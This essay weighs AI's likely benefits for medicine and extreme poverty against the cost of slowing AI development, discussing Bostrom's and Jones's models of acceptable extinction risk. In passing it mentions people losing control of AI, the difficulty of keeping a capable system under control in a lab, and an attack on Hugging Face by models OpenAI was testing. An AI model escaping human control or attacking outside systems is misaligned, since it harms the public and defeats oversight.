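As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. But Nimbus, which found the drug, used physics simulations as well as machine learning and aimed at a known target. The company's head of research rejects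 the label "first AI-approved drug".

Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions one for the nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994 showed limited benefit. The company Schrödinger stopped developing another drug after it killed two patients.

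The most-cited count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they found that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2. The phase 1 rate of 87% is well above the industry's usual 40 to 65%. The phase 2 rate of 40% is hard to interpret. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an industry average of 29%, but others put the average near 40%, which would mean no improvement. With only ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74%.

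*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that researchers may not yet understand. Another explanation, less flattering to AI, is that many AI companies chose familiar targets and chemistry, which made safety problems less likely from the start.

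### Why the proofs came first

In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but it has yet to produce an approved cure. This is largely because a proof is far easier to check than a treatment. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a program can then verify that each step follows from the ones before. Checking is quick and cheap, and a failed attempt harms nobody, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches at once and learn from the ones that work.

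No program can verify that a drug cures lung fibrosis. Insilico will wait three years for trial results on one molecule, and if the drug fails, the trial may not show why. Testing thousands of molecules on patients at once would be unethical and unaffordable. Biologists may also need a fact that nobody has measured, whereas a mathematical problem contains, at least in principle, everything needed to solve it.

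In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It learned from well over 100,000 known structures that biologists had collected over half a century, and researchers could test its predictions against structures they had not yet published. AI may therefore quickly solve other biological problems that have plenty of data and a fast, reliable test. Predicting whether a drug will prevent dementia twenty years later does not meet both conditions.

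### Can the slow steps go faster?

Amodei has suggested that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of it, so 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To prove that a drug prevents fractures, a company must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

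Amodei is right that a very effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and a strong one with a *d* of 0.8 needs 25. A company can recruit 50 people for a two-group trial much faster than 800. But if the outcome takes a year to appear, the trial still takes a year. Small trials also miss rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people.

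The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can be fast. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. It gave the first volunteer a dose in March, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. The vaccine was highly effective, and infections were so common that a trial of about 30,000 people could show this within months. Money and urgency could speed up other trials too, but researchers testing drugs to prevent fractures or dementia would still have to wait for those conditions to appear.

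**Trial reform.** Regulators can let companies measure a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that predicts the outcome patients care about. The FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money, according to a study Teslo cites. But researchers needed 12 years to get bone density qualified as a surrogate for fractures, mainly because different companies held the data and none had much reason to pay for the work. Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial showed that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

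Regulators could also let early trials start sooner. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Teslo reports that sites there can begin about twice as fast as in the United States, though her evidence comes from informal interviews. Faster early trials would also supply the human data that AI lacks, since it now learns mostly from data on cells and animals.

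Government decisions can speed up or delay new treatments. In February 2026, the FDA introduced a faster route for drugs against ultra-rare diseases. But Coller (2026), a biologist who co-founded an mRNA industry group, says American politicians are blocking mRNA vaccines while Europe approves new ones.

Trial reform matters a good deal to whether cures arrive while people can still control the pace of AI. In the first hypothetical example near the beginning, the benefits came three years too late. If reform cut the ten years of trials and distribution to five, the benefits would arrive two years before people lost control, without anyone having to slow AI down.

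**Simulated trials.** Simulations can replace living subjects when scientists understand the system well. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. Companies can also use patients' records to predict how those patients would have fared on a placebo, which allows trials to have smaller placebo groups. European regulators endorsed one such method in 2022. But replacing a whole phase 3 trial would require a model of the human body, and biologists don't yet have an accurate model of a single cell. Even in *E. coli*, the bacterium they have studied most, hundreds of genes have unknown functions.

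**Automated laboratories.** In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that a robot called Adam had formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, but laboratories still do much of their work by hand. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose team spent six months tracing a project's repeated failures to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. Materials are also expensive. Making one human gene costs several hundred dollars, and the price of synthetic DNA stopped falling around 2020. Better robots and cheaper DNA would let AI test many more ideas, but they would mainly speed up discovery, which already takes less time than trials.

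### Deaths that need a discovery and deaths that need delivery

Some people die because nobody can cure their disease, and others because an existing treatment or precaution didn't reach them. The World Health Organization's estimates for 2019, the last year before the pandemic, give a rough idea of the share of deaths in each group. About 55 million people died that year.

| Cause | Share of deaths | What is mostly missing |
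|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | 32% | Both: cheap drugs prevent many deaths, but doctors can't repair a badly damaged heart or brain |
| Infections, and problems of pregnancy, birth and nutrition | 18% | Delivery |
| Cancers | 17% | Cures, though less smoking and earlier treatment would prevent many deaths |
| Injuries | 8% | Delivery, mainly of safety measures |
| Chronic lung disease | 7% | Cures, though less smoking and cleaner air would prevent many deaths |
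| Dementia | 3% | Cures |
| Other, including diabetes, kidney and liver disease | 15% | Both |

Margaret Kruk and colleagues made a more careful estimate in *The Lancet* in 2018. They compared death rates in poorer countries with those in rich countries that have strong health systems, and found 15.6 million excess deaths in 2016. Public health measures, such as clean water, could have prevented about seven million of them. The other 8.6 million people needed medical care. About 3.6 million got none, and five million got care too poor to save them.

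By that count, existing knowledge could have prevented a little over a quarter of the world's deaths. Most of the rest would have required new treatments or healthier habits. The share that existing knowledge could prevent is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out failures to use that knowledge in rich countries. Worldwide, only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control, although the pills are cheap.

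Faster discovery would help the larger group most. The smaller group includes many young children, and it shows how long a cure can go unused. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with antibiotics since the mid-twentieth century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. European regulators gave the first malaria vaccine a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization didn't recommend it for wide use until 2021, after pilot programmes in Africa. AI might also help deliver treatment, for example by advising nurses in clinics that have no doctor.

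A discovery can also make delivery easier. Works in Progress' *Cure all diseases* describes new drugs that prevent HIV infection almost completely with one dose every six months, which is much simpler for patients and clinics than a daily pill. Edward Jenner introduced the smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox kept spreading until 1977. Health workers eradicated it with the help of a freeze-dried vaccine that they could carry through hot countries without a refrigerator.

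## Could AI end extreme poverty?

Many of the people who don't get existing medicines are among the world's poorest. The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars. PPP dollars adjust for local prices, so someone at the line can buy only as much each day as $3.00 bought in the United States in 2021.

According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, 811 million people are extremely poor in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. They make up 9.8% of humanity. In 1950 the share was about 60%, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*.

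Much of that fall came from growth in China and India, which can't repeat it. Our World in Data reports that fewer than 2% of people in South Asia are now extremely poor, against 43% in sub-Saharan Africa. Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a summary of the World Bank's 2026 poverty report, adds that the world rate has not changed since 2019. If it had kept falling as fast as it did from 2000 to 2013, another 243 million people would have escaped extreme poverty. If economies grow as they did from 2015 to 2024, there will be more extremely poor people in 2030 than today, because populations grow fastest where poverty is highest. By then, 87% of them will live in sub-Saharan Africa or in places elsewhere that suffer from conflict or weak government.

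### What it would cost to fill the gap

The poverty gap is the total amount by which people fall short of the poverty line. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, the average extremely poor person in 2026 consumes $1.95 a day, which is $1.05 a day below the line, or about $383 a year. For 811 million people, the gap comes to roughly $310 billion a year in PPP dollars. The average person in the world consumes $22 a day, so world consumption is about $66 trillion a year, and the gap is a little under 0.5% of that.

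A donor would need fewer actual dollars than this because a dollar buys more in a poor country. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) converts the gap at market exchange rates and gets 0.08% of world GDP, although it uses an older, lower poverty line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices.

No government could end poverty for that price, because none knows exactly who is poor and by how much. Household surveys typically cover between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If officials asked people their income before handing out money, people would have a reason to understate it. So the study's economists trained statistical models to predict a household's poverty from things an official can check, such as what its house is made of. They used surveys from 34 countries that contain 76% of the world's poor. Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 13% to 1% this way would cost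 $211 billion a year, four times what it would cost if officials knew everyone's living standards. That is still only 19% of the cost of paying everybody a basic income equal to the poverty line.

The economists estimate a worldwide cost of $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of GDP. Using the new $3.00 poverty line raises costs by 64%. If that increase holds worldwide, the cost is about $500 billion, still under half a percent of GDP. For comparison, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five American technology companies will probably make more than $800 billion in capital investments this year. Their shareholders expect to get that money back, but taxpayers would not get back what they spent on cash transfers.

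These sums suggest that extreme poverty, measured by consumption, is mostly a problem of distribution. People already know how to send money to a phone, and the world can afford the transfers. But the estimate covers only what is technically feasible and excludes political obstacles. It is hard to pay people in a war zone, and someone raised to $3.01 a day is still very poor and may have no school or clinic nearby. Growth in rich countries makes the transfers more affordable, but nobody has paid for them even though average world consumption has risen by about 70% since 1990.

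Slowing AI development wouldn't delay cash transfers, because they don't depend on more capable AI. It would give governments more time to deliver the transfers while people can still stop AI.

### Growing out of poverty

Most people who have escaped extreme poverty did so because their economies grew. A person whose consumption grows at rate *g* each year takes ln(1.5)/ln(1 + *g*) years to get from $2 a day to $3.

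| Annual growth | From $2 to $3 a day | From $1 to $3 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 20 years | About 55 years |
| 4% | 10 years | 28 years |
| 7% | 6 years | 16 years |
| 20% | Just over 2 years | 6 years |

The growth has to reach the poorest people, and lately it hasn't. According to the World Bank, consumption among the poorest people barely grew in sub-Saharan Africa between 2019 and 2025, and shrank in the region that runs from North Africa to Pakistan.

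The 20% in the last row is a "dream scenario" from the economic chapter of Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and Amodei credits officials who got a few big decisions right, such as building industries that could export. He suggests that AI advisers to finance ministries might do as well or better, which would give poor countries 10% growth. The other 10% would come from new technology that spreads by itself, as mobile phones did across Africa without much help from charities. Better health would also make people more productive, and better crops could bring a second Green Revolution, like the one that greatly increased harvests in the twentieth century.

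At that rate, he writes, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present GDP per person in five to ten years. By his figures, the region now produces about $2,000 per person. If its population stayed the same, 20% annual growth would raise that to about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400 in ten, close to China's roughly $13,000. But the population grows by about 2.5% a year, so GDP per person would take nearly 12 years to reach China's present level.

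Amodei is less sure of this than of his predictions about biology, and is "hopeful, though not confident". A more intelligent inventor can often find a way around a technical obstacle, but an economy depends on what millions of people are willing to do. He mentions corruption, which both causes poverty and is made worse by it, and people who refuse useful technology. He also doubts that governments will or should hand economic policy to an AI system. He is more optimistic about health, and thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

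His caution is justified, because half of the dream depends on governments taking good advice and being able to act on it. South Korea and Taiwan had officials who could do that, but many of the extremely poor live under governments that can't keep a road safe. An excellent plan for export industries won't help a ministry that doesn't control the port. Ending extreme poverty, however, requires much less than the dream. If the consumption of the poorest grew by 4% a year, as fast as many countries have grown without AI, someone on $2 a day would rise above the extreme poverty line in about ten years.

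### AI's effect on growth so far

AI has added little to growth even in the United States, where companies have invested the most in it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found that building and equipping them had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because he assumes that companies import three quarters of what they buy. Rising share prices, which lead shareholders to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%.

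Both numbers measure spending on AI and exclude any effect it has on workers' productivity. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute the recent improvement in American productivity mainly to causes that came before generative AI.

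Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the case for a "J-curve", in which a new technology lowers measured productivity while firms reorganise around it and raises it later. On this view, American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had started to benefit from AI. One good year can't settle this, since productivity figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them.

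Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 0.7% in total over ten years. He assumed AI would take over only a small share of tasks, which looks too cautious after the progress of 2026. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Amodei's suggestion that AI could push growth in rich countries to 10 to 15% a year, and a former OpenAI researcher's prediction of 30% or more. Growth that fast would probably require AI to do most work, including physical work, and no country's statistics yet show AI producing such growth.

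Poor countries may gain less from AI than rich ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) projects that AI will raise productivity much less in developing economies if they keep using it as little as they do now.

### What happened when people tried it

The World Bank also argues that AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because it can supply expertise they lack. Where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, even a mediocre substitute could be valuable. Researchers have tested this idea in several countries.

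At Penda Health, a clinic chain in and around Nairobi, Kenya, clinical officers, who are not doctors, see patients on their own. AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model, checks their notes and warns them of possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who listened to a baby's heart, heard a whoosh and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer said she would have missed the defect without the tool.

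In 2025 OpenAI and Penda published a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here* reports that officers with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that all the officers who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, but that the gains depended on Penda actively encouraging them to use it. The study mainly measured mistakes on paper, which don't always harm patients, and OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

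A more rigorous trial followed, with money from the Gates Foundation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI help and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others, according to ReachMD. That difference could easily be chance. But the officers with AI made better decisions and kept better records, and their patients spent less on antibiotics.

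This is partly because nearly everyone got better anyway, which left little room for improvement. If the two groups were about equal in size, the results are compatible with anything from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. According to epocrates, detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. It quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, who said that "translating those gains into measurable patient benefit is much more challenging". The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer model might do better.

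**Schools in Nigeria.** In 2024 World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports that these pupils scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils who had been randomly left out, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. That is a large gain for six weeks, but the other pupils got no extra lessons, so the chatbot's effect can't be separated from that of the additional hours with a teacher. The researchers did not measure whether the pupils later earned more. The World Bank reports that AI tutoring has since improved learning in several other countries.

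During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send money to its poorest citizens but had no list of them. Emily Aiken and colleagues trained a program to estimate people's poverty from how they used their mobile phones. They reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the program wrongly left out 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the government's other practical options, which mainly targeted whole districts. A complete household register would have done better, but Togo didn't have one. In a separate randomised study, people who received the cash had more secure access to food and better mental health. The phone data did not show these improvements, so the method seems better at finding poor people than at measuring whether help has worked.

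Using phone data to identify the poor may not work everywhere. The World Bank calls it "not yet a solution" after disappointing results in Bangladesh. Satellite images are another possibility. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* finds that using them instead of household surveys in Togo would make ending poverty there 18% more expensive, an extra cost that might be worth paying where surveys are impossible.

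Farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the rains will come. The World Bank reports that in the Indian state of Telangana, some farmers who received AI weather forecasts spent up to a third more on their crops, and others saved as much as $560 each. These are the largest effects, so the averages were presumably smaller. Still, forecasts are cheap to copy, and dig.watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* reports that they have reached 38 million Indian farmers.

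The results for farmers come closest to showing an effect on income, but none of these studies shows that AI got families out of extreme poverty permanently. Evidence of AI's effect on people's lives is rare in general. In health care, for example, the World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles about AI measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

### Why the poorest countries may benefit last

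An AI adviser is useless without power or a signal. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank. Nearly nine in ten children in the region can't read a simple text at age ten, which also makes a chatbot less useful.

AI has spread between countries faster than earlier technologies did. Steam engines took about 80 years to get from rich countries to poorer ones and computers took about 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025, about 25% of internet users in rich countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The gap between whole populations is even wider, because far fewer people in poor countries use the internet.

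Tools from rich countries can also give bad advice elsewhere. The World Bank describes one that recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria, because it had learned from medical records in countries where doctors can afford that many. Developers can adapt such tools, but only with local data, which somebody has to pay to collect.

Poor countries that grew rich have usually done so by exporting goods made at lower wages than rich countries pay, starting with clothes and moving on to electronics. More recently, India and the Philippines have used the same advantage to sell call-centre and office work. If machines can do these jobs for less than the lowest wage, low wages will no longer give poor countries an advantage in trade. Kulveit and colleagues worry about workers whose employers no longer need them, and foreign buyers could likewise stop needing the work of entire countries.

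So far there is little sign that AI is replacing workers in developing countries outside a few industries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. Employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But the risk is low mostly because of the kind of work people do there. A chatbot can't weed a field, so it doesn't threaten a farm worker's job, but it also gives the worker little direct help. The estimate covers only generative AI, and capable robots would threaten factory work too. The greater danger is that a country such as Ethiopia might never get factory jobs like those that made Vietnam richer.

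The profits from AI are concentrated in a few companies. Furman calculates that seven companies involved in the AI boom produced about 40% of the American stock market's rise since ChatGPT appeared. Their shareholders include pension funds and many ordinary Americans, but very few people who live on $2 a day. The governments of poor countries can't easily tax these companies because they earn most of their profits elsewhere.

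### Cheaper expertise and shared gains

AI's customers may benefit more than its owners. Competition has cut the price of using a given level of AI, and companies and universities give away many capable models, which developers in poor countries can adapt without spending billions to build their own. The World Bank recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular jobs, which farmers and nurses could use through voice calls on basic phones. If a consultation that once required a specialist's time costs a few cents, a poor country gains even if it owns no AI company. This is the most convincing reply to the worry about profits, but it doesn't resolve the worry about exports, because customers in rich countries save money on call centres when workers in poor countries lose their jobs.

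Other proposals would share the profits directly. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggested that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits, for example those above 1% of the world's output. Companies might agree to this early, while such profits are unlikely and the promise costs little. But it might be hard to make a company that rich keep its promise.

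Donors could also give poor people wealth instead of a yearly income. An endowment earning 5% a year would need about $10 trillion to pay for the $500 billion of transfers each year. Van Nieuwerburgh expects building American data centres to require a similar amount of investment, about $10.3 trillion, between 2025 and 2032.

If AI raised world output by 1%, a little under half of the gain would cover the transfers, but it is unclear whether anyone would pay for them. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and most have never reached it.

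## What would waiting cost, and what could less risky AI deliver meanwhile?

Slowing AI development might delay cures, though it wouldn't delay cash transfers to the poor. About 62 million people die every year, many of them from illnesses that better medicine might prevent. When campaigners called for a moratorium on AI development in 2023, some opponents answered that people with terminal illnesses couldn't wait.

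A day's delay would lead to 170,000 more deaths, the full daily toll, only if AI would eventually prevent nearly every death. Suppose instead that AI eventually leads to treatments that prevent a third of all deaths, and that those treatments spread over twenty years. If the whole process starts a year late, about 20 million more people die, which is a third of one year's deaths. But even a small part of the daily toll is a great many people, so anyone who wants to slow AI down has to show what the delay would achieve.

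### Bostrom's case for haste

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much risk is worth taking. He adopts a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who are already alive, so extinction is bad because it kills them, not because it prevents future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

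In his simplest calculation, the average person has about 40 years left to live. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years or so. If building superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises people's expected remaining lifespan when

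(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds if *x* is below about 97%.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The result also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait. Safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let *p* be the present risk and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *M* the rate after it (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

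(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *M*)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Present risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

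If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is very high. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. People should wait longest when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but not quickly.

Bostrom also considers how people value the years they might gain. They may discount the future, valuing a year of life less the later it comes. Life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer. The thousandth year of someone's life may also be worth less to them than the fiftieth. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

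| What the model includes | Best wait if the present risk is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also a life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years |
| Also diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his analysis in which safety research advances at varying rates. Until researchers have a system that could become superintelligent, they can study only weaker ones. After that, they can test the system directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for some months, or a few years, before deploying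 it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can run informative safety tests during the pause, its length should depend on the results.

This advice assumes people will still be in control when they reach the harbor. A company would have to keep an extremely capable system under control in its laboratory, yet the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was only testing. The company would also need a lead over its rivals, and Bostrom says present leads are only a few months and one company's pause ends when a competitor catches up.

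### How much safety a year has to buy

Bostrom's model also overstates how many people die during a short wait. It uses an annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%. The true rate is about 0.75%, since 62 million of roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. Forty years is a fair estimate of how long the average person has left to live, but most of those deaths will come decades from now, and only deaths during the delay count against waiting.

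Suppose that a year's delay costs 0.75% of the living and the present risk is 20%. If a company launches superintelligence now, each person has an 80% chance of surviving the launch. If it launches in a year, when the risk is *y*, the chance is 0.9925 × (1 − *y*). Waiting is better if

0.9925 × (1 − *y*) > 0.8,

which means that *y* has to be below about 19.4%. The delay therefore pays if it cuts the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. With Bostrom's death rate, it would have to cut the risk by about two points.

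The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay is roughly 0.75% × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk, so it changes little with the size of the risk. If the risk is 50%, safety researchers need to remove about 0.4 percentage points of it in that year, which may be easy. If it is 2%, they need to remove more than a third of it. If it is below 0.75%, even removing all of it would not justify a year's delay on this measure. People who think the risk is tiny therefore have good reason to oppose delay, while those who think it is substantial should favour delay unless they think safety research is making almost no progress.

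The lower death rate makes the best wait in Bostrom's formula much longer. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. The change is smaller if people discount the future by 3% and expect life to become twice as good, in which case the best wait rises from zero to a little under two and a half years.

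Nobody knows how much risk a year of research would remove. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If a year of research cut a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, the reduction would be more than three times what is needed to justify the deaths from a year's delay. But a pause saves lives only if people learn something useful during it.

### People not yet born

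If future generations count, waiting becomes much more attractive. The deaths during a delay are still a terrible loss, but they don't end humanity. The main drawback of waiting is then that something else, such as nuclear war, might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about 29 years, by which time the risk is below 1%.

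Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. He left future generations out of the new calculation but says he may examine them in later work.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones found that the answer also depends on what AI provides. In the model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI either kills everyone immediately or raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. He calculated the highest risk that society should accept:

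| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once, same death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Quickly (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Very quickly (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The number *γ* (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it is about 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite consumption would not justify much risk. Longer lives have no such limit in the model, so if Jones is right to prefer a *γ* above 1, only better medicine could justify a large risk.

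In Jones's model, giving more weight to future people usually lowers the acceptable risk from AI. If AI brings only wealth, that risk falls towards zero as their weight increases. But if AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of his examples, because future people would live longer too. In a simpler example, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

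These numbers are high because society in the model has one chance to use AI. If people could get the same longer lives a century later with less risk, nearly everyone in a long future would still benefit, so someone who cared about the future would wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best if it makes AI safer, but his model leaves out that possibility. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extends his work to include pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in the model in some cases where it previously had not been.

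### Can faster progress make people safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the Oxford economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argue that slowing technology can itself be dangerous because the world already has dangerous technologies. If each level of technology carries some yearly chance of catastrophe, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. Progress also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise for a while and then fall.

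In their example, a ten-year jump forward in technology raises humanity's chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. Freezing technology at today's level would make an eventual catastrophe certain, because the world would face the same yearly risk forever.

The result depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from developing new technologies, as it would with superintelligence, faster progress may raise or lower the total risk. If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, its timing makes no difference, and people can avoid the danger only by never making it. The result also assumes that governments balance safety and consumption sensibly, and a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse it.

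Most importantly for AI, their argument is about speeding up all technologies together. They give a counterexample in which a dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and a catastrophe that people might otherwise have avoided becomes certain. AI companies could be creating a similar mismatch if they double the pace of AI development while alignment research and lawmaking continue at their old speed. AI might speed up alignment research too, but the argument doesn't show that it will do so enough to prevent this mismatch.

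In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. Faster growth brings both more wealth and more safety up to that rate, but beyond it people face a trade-off between the two. Nobody has measured whether AI development is above or below that rate.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that this kind of result applies to an economy that humans still control. If powerful AI's values become fixed before people realise that growth is raising the risk, people may never take the safety measures that were supposed to follow. Getting rich quickly makes humanity safer only if people keep enough control over AI to use their wealth for safety.

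### Consent and other objections

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and he thinks most would find the question absurd. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of acting on the model anyway because people supposedly misunderstand their own interests.

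He points out that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in the model even when the risk is 95%. This happens only when safety research is making almost no progress, so waiting would gain almost nothing. Still, a rule that subjects everyone to such a gamble because nobody knows how to make it safer is a poor guide to policy.

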